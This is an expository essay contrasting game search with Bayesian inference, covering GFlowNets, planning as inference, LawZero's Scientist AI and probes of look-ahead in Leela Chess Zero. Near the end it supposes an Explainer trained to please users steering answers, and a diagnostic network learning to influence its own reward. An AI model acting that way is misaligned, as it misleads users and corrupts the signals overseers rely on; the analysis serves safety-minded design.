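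The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. Suppose players A and B each name 0 or 1, and A wins if the numbers differ. A can win by going second, because for every number B names, there is a different one. But A loses by going first, because there is no number that differs from both 0 and 1. Ravanbakhsh and Greiner note that minimum and maximum can change places if the players may choose at random. If A and B each choose by tossing a coin, each wins half the time, whoever goes first.

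Swapping the order of a maximum and a sum also generally changes the result. Suppose a coin toss decides between the 0.9 and 0.3 leaves in branch A, while B gives 0.5 either way. A player who moves before the toss does best by choosing A, which averages 0.6. A player who sees the toss first chooses A when it leads to 0.9 and B otherwise, which averages 0.7. Sums over hypotheses give the same total in any order, and a doctor with two test results reaches the same posterior whichever arrived first.

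A player has to choose even without an opponent. The player still picks A when the replies are random, and someone planning a journey compares routes even though nobody is trying to delay them. Planning without an adversary uses both maximums and sums, and the preference for one outcome over another enters through the maximum.

Weighing hypotheses can also involve picking a best move, when the forecast is about somebody else's choices. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a forecaster has to estimate which move the grandmaster will consider best, so the likelihood may include a maximum over moves. The forecaster need not care who wins. Bengio and colleagues expect their Scientist AI to predict the behaviour of agents in this way without being an agent.

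### The single most probable hypothesis

Some inference does involve choosing a single best explanation. Statisticians often want the most probable complete explanation of the evidence, meaning one that gives a value to every unknown. The medical example has four complete explanations, one for each strain. The most probable is the strain of A that tests positive 90% of the time, with a posterior probability of 41%.

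The most probable complete explanation may not include the most probable illness. Suppose the strains of A tested positive 60% and 0% of the time instead. The strain that tests positive 60% of the time would still be the most probable complete explanation, but B would be the more probable illness, by 62.5% to 37.5%. Park and Darwiche (2011) discuss this problem in fault diagnosis in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*. An engineer wants the most probable set of broken components, but the most probable complete state of the machine usually contains a different set.

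The algorithms are still nearly identical. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the update rules for adding up explanations and for finding the best one, and the only difference is that the second replaces a sum with a maximum. Both methods save work by taking out common factors, since $ab+ac=a(b+c)$ and, for nonnegative numbers, $\max(ab,ac)=a\max(b,c)$. This makes both calculations fast when the direct dependencies between the variables form no loops.

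A search for the best explanation also resembles a game search in that both can skip some options. Each further detail multiplies an explanation's probability by a number no greater than one, so an algorithm can drop a partial explanation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far. In this respect, a network trained to output only the best explanation is closer to a policy network than a network trained to output a posterior is. But the best explanation is the one with the highest product of prior and fit to the evidence, and there is no opponent.

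Picking a best move and weighing hypotheses become even more alike when the posterior is sharply peaked. Suppose the patient tests positive ten times out of ten, and the results are independent given the strain. The posterior probability of the strain that tests positive 90% of the time rises from 41% after one test to 99.4% after ten. The sum over four strains is then almost equal to its largest term, so a network could give nearly correct probabilities by finding the most probable strain and ignoring the rest.

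Bengio and colleagues want to sum over hypotheses for cases where the posterior is spread out. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, they want the system to report the overall probability of harm instead of settling on one explanation. Suppose the leading theory has a probability of 40% and implies that a drug is safe, while two others, at 30% each, imply that it is dangerous. Picking the most probable theory would mean treating the drug as safe, but averaging over all three gives a 60% probability that it is dangerous.

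### How hard are the two problems?

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, so it needs a version of chess that can grow. *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes the version Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used in 1981, which has an $n \times n$ board, one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board gets larger. They proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein arranged chess pieces so that play imitates a game on logical formulas already known to be this hard, and brute-force search shows that exponential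 time is enough.

For inference, the standard test case is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, each with a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Park and Darwiche show how such a network can encode a logical puzzle. For the formula "neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$, and not $x_3$", a fair coin flip sets each of the three variables to true or false, and additional variables compute whether the formula holds. It holds in one of the eight equally likely cases, so its probability is 1/8, and computing that probability amounts to counting solutions. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is #P-hard, where #P is the class of solution-counting problems.

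Even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the proofs by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1996) extends the result to surprisingly restricted problems.

The table lists yes-or-no versions of these problems, and each class contains the ones above it. PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P.

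| Problem | Operations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does any complete explanation exceed a given probability? | Maximum, product | NP-complete |
| Does the evidence exceed a given probability? | Sum, product | PP-complete |
| Does any setting of some variables exceed it, summed over the rest? | Maximum, sum, product | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete |
| Who wins at chess, if a draw rule keeps games short? | Alternating maximum and minimum | PSPACE-complete |
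| Who wins at chess without a draw rule? | Alternating maximum and minimum | EXPTIME-complete |
| Who wins at chess if no position may repeat? | Alternating maximum and minimum | EXPSPACE-complete |

The chess results that Bläser and Czerner collect depend heavily on the rules about draws. A game is "short" here if its length grows only as a power of the board size. Tournament chess has a draw rule that keeps games short in this sense, so its natural generalization belongs in the PSPACE row.

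Adding up hypotheses is harder than it may look from the table. Ravanbakhsh and Greiner cite Toda's theorem, which implies that a game with a fixed number of turns ranks below the sum-product problem in difficulty, however many decisions each turn contains. Games rank above sums only when the number of turns can grow with problem size.

### What hardness implies for a trained network

A network of fixed depth does the same number of steps for every input. For problems that can grow without limit, the hardness results suggest that a network of practical size will get some inputs wrong, whether it learned from a search or from a simulator. Strictly, they imply nothing about chess on a standard board, which has finitely many positions, so an enormous table could hold all the answers.

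The hardness proofs don't show how common hard inputs are. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's remark that players "would have a hard time" reaching the positions in their proof. Huggins notes that inference in Bayesian networks becomes difficult when their tables contain probabilities close to 0 or 1, which let the networks encode logical puzzles. Dagum and Luby give an efficient sampling algorithm for networks whose table probabilities don't vary too much.

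The difficulty of a problem isn't evidence that a network searches internally either. A search through exponentially many lines of play doesn't fit into a few dozen layers, and neither does a sum over exponentially many hypotheses. Small trees fit easily in both cases. For the two-branch tree, a network could compute the four leaves in one stage, combine each pair in the next, and then either compare the results or normalize them. A researcher who found the four leaf values inside the network still wouldn't know which calculation it performs. Changing the 0.9 to 1 could distinguish the two calculations, because it would leave the minimax values the same but raise the posterior probability of A from 54.5% to 56.5%.

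Playing a game with a huge tree well doesn't always require search, as Fraenkel later showed with nim. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim can have more possible moves than chess, yet its winning strategy is simple. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column has an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two from the heap of 3. A network could play nim perfectly by learning this rule, without representing any later moves.

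Inference has similar shortcuts. If every possible bias of a coin is equally probable beforehand, the posterior predictive probability of heads is an average over infinitely many hypotheses, but after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses it equals $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Seven heads in ten tosses therefore give a probability of 8/12 for heads on the next toss. An inference network could learn to compute this from the counts without representing any hypothesis. Nobody knows a comparable formula for chess or for most realistic posteriors, so a network may instead use learned patterns, a short internal search or a mixture of the two.

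## Can drawing samples from a posterior be treated as seeking a reward?

Calculating a posterior does not involve choosing between hypotheses, but a GFlowNet samples from a posterior by making a series of choices, and a reward guides its training. This complicates the contrast that Bengio and colleagues draw between pursuing a goal and estimating probabilities. If sampling from a posterior is a way of maximizing a reward, then the lack of a reward can't distinguish an inference network from a game player.

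### Building a theory step by step

Suppose a car doesn't start, and the only possible faults are a flat battery and a blown fuse. A theory is then a list of the faults the car has.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of not starting | Reward (prior × likelihood) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery only | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Blown fuse only | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Both | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 20% |

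The remaining prior probability, 0.76, belongs to cars with neither fault, which always start. Dividing each reward by the sum of the rewards, 0.20, gives the posterior. When theories have dozens of parts, there are too many to list, so a GFlowNet has to learn the right proportions from the rewards of the theories it builds.

The network starts with an empty list and adds one fault. It then either stops or adds the other fault. Its forward policy, $P_F$, gives the probability of each action. The network can reach the theory with both faults in two ways, battery first or fuse first. A backward policy, $P_B$, divides the credit for a finished theory among the routes that lead to it, and here each of the two routes gets half.

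Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, describe a widely used training loss known as trajectory balance. For a route $\tau$ that passes through the partial theories $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and ends in the finished theory $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\prod_t P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\,\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

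Here $R(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ is the network's estimate of the sum of all rewards. Suppose $Z$ is already correct but the network gives every action a probability of one half. The route to "flat battery only" then has 0.20 × ½ × ½ = 0.05 in the numerator and 0.12 in the denominator. The loss is 0.77, and because the numerator is smaller than the denominator, training raises the probabilities along this route. The route that adds the battery and then the fuse also has 0.05 in the numerator, but its denominator is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02, so training lowers the probabilities along it.

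The loss is zero on every route when the network starts with the battery 70% of the time, stops with probability 6/7 after starting with the battery, and stops with probability 2/3 after starting with the fuse. It then produces "flat battery only" with the correct probability, 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6.

This works for any set of theories. Zero loss means $Z\prod P_F$ equals $R(x)\prod P_B$ for every route. If we sum both sides over all the routes to a theory $x$, the left side becomes $Z$ times the probability that the network produces $x$. On the right, the backward probabilities of those routes sum to one, which leaves $R(x)$. The network therefore produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. When the reward is prior times likelihood, $Z$ is the $P(d)$ in Bayes' rule.

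### A reward whose maximum is the posterior

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize expected reward. In the car example, the best policy would always build "flat battery only", so it would be useless for sampling. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability. It maximizes expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions.

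Tiapkin and colleagues proved that training a GFlowNet is a problem of this kind. For a fixed backward policy, the agent receives $\log P_B$ for each building step and $\log R(x)$ for the finished object, with $\lambda = 1$. The best policy is exactly the forward policy that samples objects in proportion to $R(x)$.

Earlier work had missed the rewards for the building steps and concluded that the equivalence held only when every object has a single route. Without these rewards, entropy-regularized learning favours objects that can be built in many ways. It would produce the theory with both faults 33% of the time instead of 20%, because each of the theory's two routes would count with the full reward of 0.04. The correction adds $\log ½$ to the reward for each route, which cuts each route's weight to 0.02.

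The proof also gives the score of any policy. If $q$ is the policy's distribution over routes and $p$ is the target distribution, the expected reward plus entropy is

$$V=\log Z-\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

Maximizing the sum minimizes the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures an inference network's distance from the posterior. In the car example the maximum score is log 0.20, or −1.61, and only exact sampling achieves it. A policy that always builds "flat battery only" scores log 0.12, or −2.12. Its average reward is higher than the exact sampler's, but it has no entropy, which lowers its score by more than the extra reward raises it.

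Something in posterior sampling therefore does correspond to a reward, and the training procedures can coincide too. When a GFlowNet learns from routes it has sampled itself, a step that reduces the trajectory-balance loss is, on average, a policy gradient step. Policy gradient is a standard reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of actions with above-average returns. Tiapkin and colleagues also trained GFlowNets with an adapted reinforcement learning algorithm, Munchausen DQN. On a molecule-design task with about $10^{16}$ possible states, this algorithm found more distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than the specialized GFlowNet methods did.

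However, the same sampler can also come from a calculation that maximizes nothing. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to ordinary reinforcement learning by evaluating a random policy, which means computing the average reward of an agent that acts at random. The two-branch tree from the comparison of moves and illnesses illustrates this. A random agent gets an average reward of 0.6 from branch A, whose leaves have values of 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.5 from branch B. Choosing branches in proportion to these averages gives A a probability of 54.5%, and choosing leaves within A in the same way gives the 0.9 leaf 75%. Each leaf in the tree is then sampled with probability proportional to its value. The equivalence with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that a trained sampler contains anything that seeks reward, since the same distribution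 solves both the maximization problem and one that only requires evaluating a random policy.

### Tree search for a better sampler

A GFlowNet can even learn from a tree search. Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used a form of MCTS that looks several building steps ahead. In place of the maximum over the next actions, it computes

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$$

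where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of an action, with the entropy bonus included. In the car example, each $e^{Q(a)}$ is the total reward that flows through an action, so this is the logarithm of a sum of priors times likelihoods. The search thus estimates how much posterior probability lies beyond each action.

Morozov and colleagues tested the method on a four-dimensional grid with high rewards near the corners and wide areas of very low reward between them. They measured the distance between the true distribution and 200,000 samples from the network. A network trained on the search's estimates approached the true distribution faster than one trained without search, even when it sampled without search. Using the search in both training and sampling worked best. On a harder task with up to $2\times10^{22}$ states, they used the search only for sampling. It always improved the match between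 sampling probabilities and rewards, though sometimes only slightly.

This is very close to AlphaZero's training loop, but the network distils a more accurate set of proportions. A network can therefore learn a posterior from a tree search, and its use of look-ahead wouldn't show that it maximizes reward.

Other researchers use search to pull the sampler away from the true proportions. In *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a chemist looking for a useful molecule often cares more about finding good candidates quickly than about sampling them in the right proportions. Their method runs MCTS with AlphaZero's selection rule and mixes the GFlowNet's probabilities with a second set, which depends on how far each action's search value lies above the lowest one. If the GFlowNet gives actions A and B probabilities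 of 54.5% and 45.5%, and their search values are 0.6 and 0.5, the second set gives almost all its probability to A. An equal mixture gives A about 77%.

One mixing weight sets how greedy the method is, and developers have a practical reason to raise it. Morozov and colleagues also list combinatorial optimization, the search for the best of a huge number of combinations, among the successful applications of GFlowNets. A GFlowNet's architecture therefore doesn't show whether its developers want a faithful sample or the best object.

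### Planning as a question about the past

Planning can also be treated as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to do this by adding an imaginary observation of success, whose probability after an action $a$ in a state $s$ is $e^{r(s,a)}$, where $r$ is the reward. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant from all of them.) Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the agent took each action, given that it succeeded at every step.

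If $P(a\mid s)$ is the probability of an action before anyone considers its reward, the answer is

$$P(a\mid s,\text{success})\;\propto\;P(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $e^{Q(s,a)}$ is the probability of success from this step on. This is Bayes' rule, with actions in place of hypotheses and success in place of evidence. The unknowns differ from those in a diagnosis, however. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out that this inference covers the agent's own future actions and observations.

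The method works well when each action has only one possible result, because the most probable course of action is then the one with the highest total reward. But it fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of −3, while a gamble gives 0 with a probability of 10% and −10 otherwise. The safe option is better on average, with an expected reward of −3 against −9. But a reward of $r$ implies a probability of success of $e^r$, which is $e^{-3}$, or 5%, for the safe option and averages slightly over 10% for the gamble. If the two options have equal prior probabilities, the gamble has a posterior probability of 67%.

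This is a correct inference, since someone who hears only that the agent succeeded should suspect that it gambled and won. But it is bad advice, because choosing to gamble doesn't improve the gamble's odds. Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can influence its luck as well as its actions. The remedy is to hold the probabilities of chance events fixed and let only the policy vary. The safe option then gets 99.8% of the probability, because its weight is $e^{-3}$ and the gamble's is $e^{-9}$.

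The error does not arise when a GFlowNet builds a theory. Adding a blown fuse to a list always produces a list with a blown fuse, so chance affects only which action the network samples. Entropy-regularized planning and posterior sampling can coincide in this deterministic setting, but they differ in most real decisions, where chance also affects what an action leads to.

### Planning as its own type of inference

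*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) argues that planning under uncertainty matches none of the usual types of inference. The earlier coin-toss example illustrates the differences. The player sees the coin before choosing a move. Move A wins with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.3 after tails, and move B wins with probability 0.5 either way.

| Type of inference | Treatment of the move | Treatment of the coin | Result |
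|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with equally likely moves | Average | Average | 0.55 |
| Most probable explanation | Maximum, jointly with the coin | Maximum, jointly with the move | 0.45 |
| Marginal MAP | Maximum, fixed before the toss | Average | 0.60 |
| Planning | Maximum, after seeing the toss | Average | 0.70 |

The 0.45 is the probability of the best single sequence of events, in which the coin lands heads and A wins. The other results are overall chances of winning. Only the planning row describes a player who can adapt to how the coin lands.

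Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues express all these types as one optimization problem. Each looks for a distribution $q$ over states and actions that scores well on the same measure of fit and reward, and they differ only in which entropies count as a bonus. For ordinary marginal inference, each step from a state $x_t$ to the next state contributes

$$H_q(x_{t+1},a_t\mid x_t)$$

which covers both the action $a_t$ and its result. For planning, the contribution is

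$$H_q(x_{t+1}\mid a_t,x_t)$$

which leaves out the entropy of the action itself. Uncertainty about the world still counts, but there is no bonus for keeping several actions in play. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, derive the same difference as a correction to the entropy used in marginal inference.

Marginal inference treats an action as one more unknown and spreads probability over actions as it does over illnesses, whereas planning treats the action as a choice. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues find that other types of inference are adequate for planning only when chance plays a small role. Their definition of planning also includes a parameter for attitude to risk. With the exponentiated rewards that Levine uses, a planner would still pick the gamble. It picks the safe option once the parameter is close enough to zero that it maximizes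 ordinary expected reward in effect.

Training an inference network on posteriors does not inherently lead it to drop the entropy term for some of its unknowns. But a user could get a plan from the network by asking what people did in cases that turned out well. The user would then be supplying the goal, and would risk repeating the error with the gamble.

### Visit counts as a compromise

AlphaZero's search also has a hidden penalty for straying from its starting probabilities. Under its selection rule, each visit shrinks a move's exploration bonus, so the moves' totals of average value and bonus even out over time. If they all approach some number $m$, and $n$ is the total number of simulations, rearranging the rule gives each move's share of the visits:

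$$\frac{N(a)}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{m-Q(a)}$$

Grill, Altché and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) that these shares approximately maximize the expected value of the move minus a penalty for departing from the policy network's probabilities, weighted by roughly $c/\sqrt{n}$. The search is therefore a kind of regularized reinforcement learning, like GFlowNet training but with a different form of penalty.

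In the earlier example, the policy network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their average values were 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. With $c=1$ and 100 simulations, the formula gives visit shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Measuring the departure from the policy network in the opposite direction would lead to a more familiar solution, with shares proportional to

$$P(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

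For the same penalty weight, $\lambda=0.1$, this gives 69%, 25% and 6%. The policy network's probability acts as the prior and the exponentiated value as the likelihood. Visit counts thus look much like a posterior over which move is best, and distilling them looks much like amortized inference.

The resemblance weakens as the search gets longer. If the average values stay the same, the share of move A rises from 67% after 100 simulations to 93% after 10,000, because the penalty weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In the limit, all the visits go to the best move. More computation doesn't concentrate a posterior in this way. If a patient's test leaves illness A at 54.5%, a sampler with a thousand times more computation gives an estimate closer to 54.5%, but the uncertainty about the illness remains.

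### Temperature

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is often called a temperature, and lowering it moves a sampler from matching a distribution toward maximizing a score. In the medical example, the odds of illness A against illness B are 1.2 to 1, so a faithful sampler names A 54.5% of the time. Dividing the log rewards by $\lambda$ raises the odds to the power $1/\lambda$. At a temperature of one tenth, the odds become $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 to 1, and the sampler names A 86% of the time. At one hundredth, they exceed 80 million to 1. The sampler has become a maximizer, although its architecture and its ranking of the hypotheses have not changed.

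No particular temperature marks the change from matching to maximizing, but for a posterior, only a temperature of 1 is correct. At 0.1, the sampler behaves as if the patient had tested positive ten times, with results independent given the illness, when there was only one test. The sampler is therefore overconfident, and anyone could detect the error by comparing its probabilities with the frequency of the illnesses.

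Rewards in general have no correct temperature. Levine notes that lowering the temperature is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by a constant. A programmer who gives a delivery robot one point per parcel could just as well have given it ten, so whether the robot "matches" or "maximizes" depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Bayes' rule removes this choice, because the reward is the log prior plus the log likelihood, and the probabilities fix its scale.

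Developers often choose a low temperature. In the molecule task, Tiapkin and colleagues raised each molecule's predicted protein-binding strength to powers between 4 and 16. At a power of 16, a molecule with a 20% better score than another appears about 18 times as often in the target distribution. They also point out that lowering $\lambda$ alone biases the sampler. The rewards for the building steps must shrink by the same factor, or the number of routes to an object will again affect how often it appears.

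### The Explainer and its deliberation

The Scientist AI could come to resemble AlphaZero through its slower way of answering questions. In LawZero's 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues pair the Predictor with an Explainer, a model trained to propose statements relevant to a query. These statements are latent, meaning the data don't directly show whether they are true. For example, if a newspaper reports that a drug works, the Explainer has to include the statement "the drug works" among its proposals. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each statement and averages its answer over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

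For a proposed statement $z$, the average follows from the rules of probability:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $Q$ stands for the Predictor's probabilities, not the value of an action. Suppose the Predictor, asked directly, gives a mathematical conjecture a 40% probability of being true. The Explainer then proposes a lemma that would help prove it. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 60%, and gives the conjecture 90% if the lemma is true and 20% if it is false. Weighting these by the lemma's probability gives the conjecture 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%.

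A developer could then train the Predictor to give 62% directly. This hypothetical step would restore much of the likeness to AlphaZero. The network would guide a slow procedure and then learn to imitate its result, so the training targets would change as the network improved. The network's errors would also carry over into those targets. In AlphaZero, the results of finished games, which the rules decide, provide an outside check on the value output. The Predictor would need a similar check from recorded data, because probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

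The two procedures would still use their results differently. A chess search looks for good lines and discards bad ones, so its conclusion depends on which lines it selects, even when every evaluation is correct. But when averaging over explanations, any statement the Explainer proposes leads to the same answer, as long as the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another.

Real predictors are not perfectly consistent, so the Explainer can influence the answer through its choice of statement. Suppose the Explainer had instead proposed that a claimed counterexample is valid. The Predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and gives the conjecture 60% if the counterexample fails and 0% if it is valid, so the average is now 42%. The change of statement has moved the answer by 20 percentage points, and distillation would store the result in the network's weights.

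Whether that amounts to steering depends on what the Explainer's training favours. If it favours statements that help account for the data, the Explainer should learn to propose those that correct the Predictor's errors. An Explainer trained to please the user could learn to propose the lemma to hopeful mathematicians and the counterexample to sceptical ones. In a related case, Bengio and colleagues require that any learned component that chooses which tools to use be judged only by improvement in the training objective, never by its effect on the world. The same rule would have to apply to the Explainer before anyone distilled its deliberation.

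### What the reward is about

A faithful posterior sampler matches a distribution, whereas AlphaZero's search moves towards a maximum the longer it runs. But matching a distribution doesn't by itself make a system harmless. A delivery robot trained with Levine's method at a temperature of 1 also matches a distribution, in which sequences of actions that deliver more parcels are more probable. It still steers the world towards delivered parcels, though less strongly than a maximizer would. Conversely, a program that always reports the most probable fault in a car is a maximizer, but the score it maximizes is over theories.

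The more important difference is therefore whether actions can change what the reward depends on. The reward for the theory "flat battery only" depends on the prior and the recorded fact that the car didn't start. Building the theory or showing it to a mechanic changes neither. A delivery robot's reward depends on where the parcels end up, which its actions can change. AlphaZero's reward likewise depends on the position its moves lead to, although that position exists only on a board.

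A GFlowNet's reward is independent of the network's effects on the world only while the data behind the reward stay fixed. Suppose a garage rewarded the network each time a mechanic confirmed its diagnosis. Mechanics tend to check the fault someone has suggested, so if a car had two faults, the mechanic would confirm whichever one the network named, and the network's output would affect its reward. If the garage instead rewarded the network for satisfied customers, the same trajectory-balance loss would train it to name whichever faults customers are happiest to pay to fix.

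## What has been found inside game-playing networks?

A network's training target doesn't determine how it computes its answers, so researchers have examined the activations of game-playing networks, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output. Some of this work concerns the current board position. As *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network represents whether a player has both bishops, and Karvonen found a representation of the board in a network trained only on lists of moves. A network can have such concepts without representing any later move.

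The evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, which learned from the results of a search, and from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, which learned from rewards with no search to copy.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network without its usual search. Their version has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned from searches guided by an earlier network. It is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations on the move's starting and ending squares. The team guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

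They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which line to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Many involve sacrifices, and in 83% the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The results therefore describe Leela only in unusually tactical positions that it solves.

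The first test, activation patching, measures how much the network relies on the information in one place. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the winning move lost probability, Leela was using information held on that square in that layer.

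In the puzzle described earlier, White sacrifices a knight on g6 to give checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers had changed the board only on h6, so patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6.

The same pattern held across the dataset. The rook move is the third in its line, counting both sides' moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

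The second test concerned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions (here, squares). One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

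Other heads seem to compute the consequences of later moves. Of Leela's 360 heads, 22 connect squares a knight's move apart, and others follow the moves of bishops or rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that made the third move from carrying information away from its landing square. In the example, these would be the rook heads, and the square would be h4. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

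Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe predicted where the third move lands with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so this result needs the support of the other two tests. Together, the three tests are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, although they don't reveal the full algorithm.

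### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves in a line, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move's square with low accuracy, though still better than a probe on a random network.

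The effects depended on which squares the moves in the line landed on. The head Jenner's team found in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and less when the first three moves landed on different squares. It also responded to later captures. If the fourth move captured the piece that had made the third, the head carried information back from the fifth. The network thus seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths, as a general procedure would, but the mechanism responds to a particular pattern of moves.

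Minimax search depends on the opponent's replies, but when a reply landed on a square of its own, patching that square had no significant direct effect in either study. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. Cruz found that probes can read the replies from the activations, so Leela does represent them in some form.

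To test whether Leela follows more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is partly arithmetic, because the probabilities add up to one and lowering one raises the others. But later moves in both lines affected the odds, so Leela can look ahead along two lines in the same position.

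In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how separate such lines are. They approximated the layers of BT4, a newer Leela network, with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, detects enemy knights, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 features whose removal most affected the move's probability.

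The feature sets for the two rival moves overlapped by 7.05% on average, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. About 13 of every 100 features in each set were therefore shared. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three in every 100. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's set by 67.1% on average, but those in the rival move's set by 1.8%.

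BT4 therefore seems to compute the scores of alternative moves largely in parallel and compare them mainly at the output. Its design favors this, because each move's score depends on the final activations of just two squares. AlphaZero's search compares moves much earlier, since the value of one move affects how many simulations the others get. Scoring several lines by where they lead and choosing the highest would still count as a simple form of internal search, but it is difficult to show that the scores measure where the lines lead.

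One position that Lin and colleagues analysed illustrates this difficulty. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. The network did contain relevant information, since one of its features marked the squares that a black rook defended, and h7 was not among them. When the researchers copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

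But BT4's scores for this position also depended on White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detected it had almost the same effect. The researchers conclude that the network overestimated defensive considerations. A search program would have scored the move as a win with or without the pawn.

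### Search or pattern recognition?

The patching results do not rule out the possibility that Leela has memorized a great many patterns that extend over several moves, rather than learned a search algorithm. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include whether a rook can reach h4, so disturbing the activations on h4 would disrupt the pattern too. The difference would show in unfamiliar positions, where an algorithm should still work but patterns learned from ordinary games might not.

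One critic tested this with composed chess problems, which are meant to be surprising and hard to guess. The critic selected 1,895 problems in which White had exactly one winning move, and Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half. In the mating problems it solved, Leela gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, though a player who had seen the checkmate would have been confident. It gave White about 30% in the mating problems it failed. When White had much less material, the winning probability dropped to around zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

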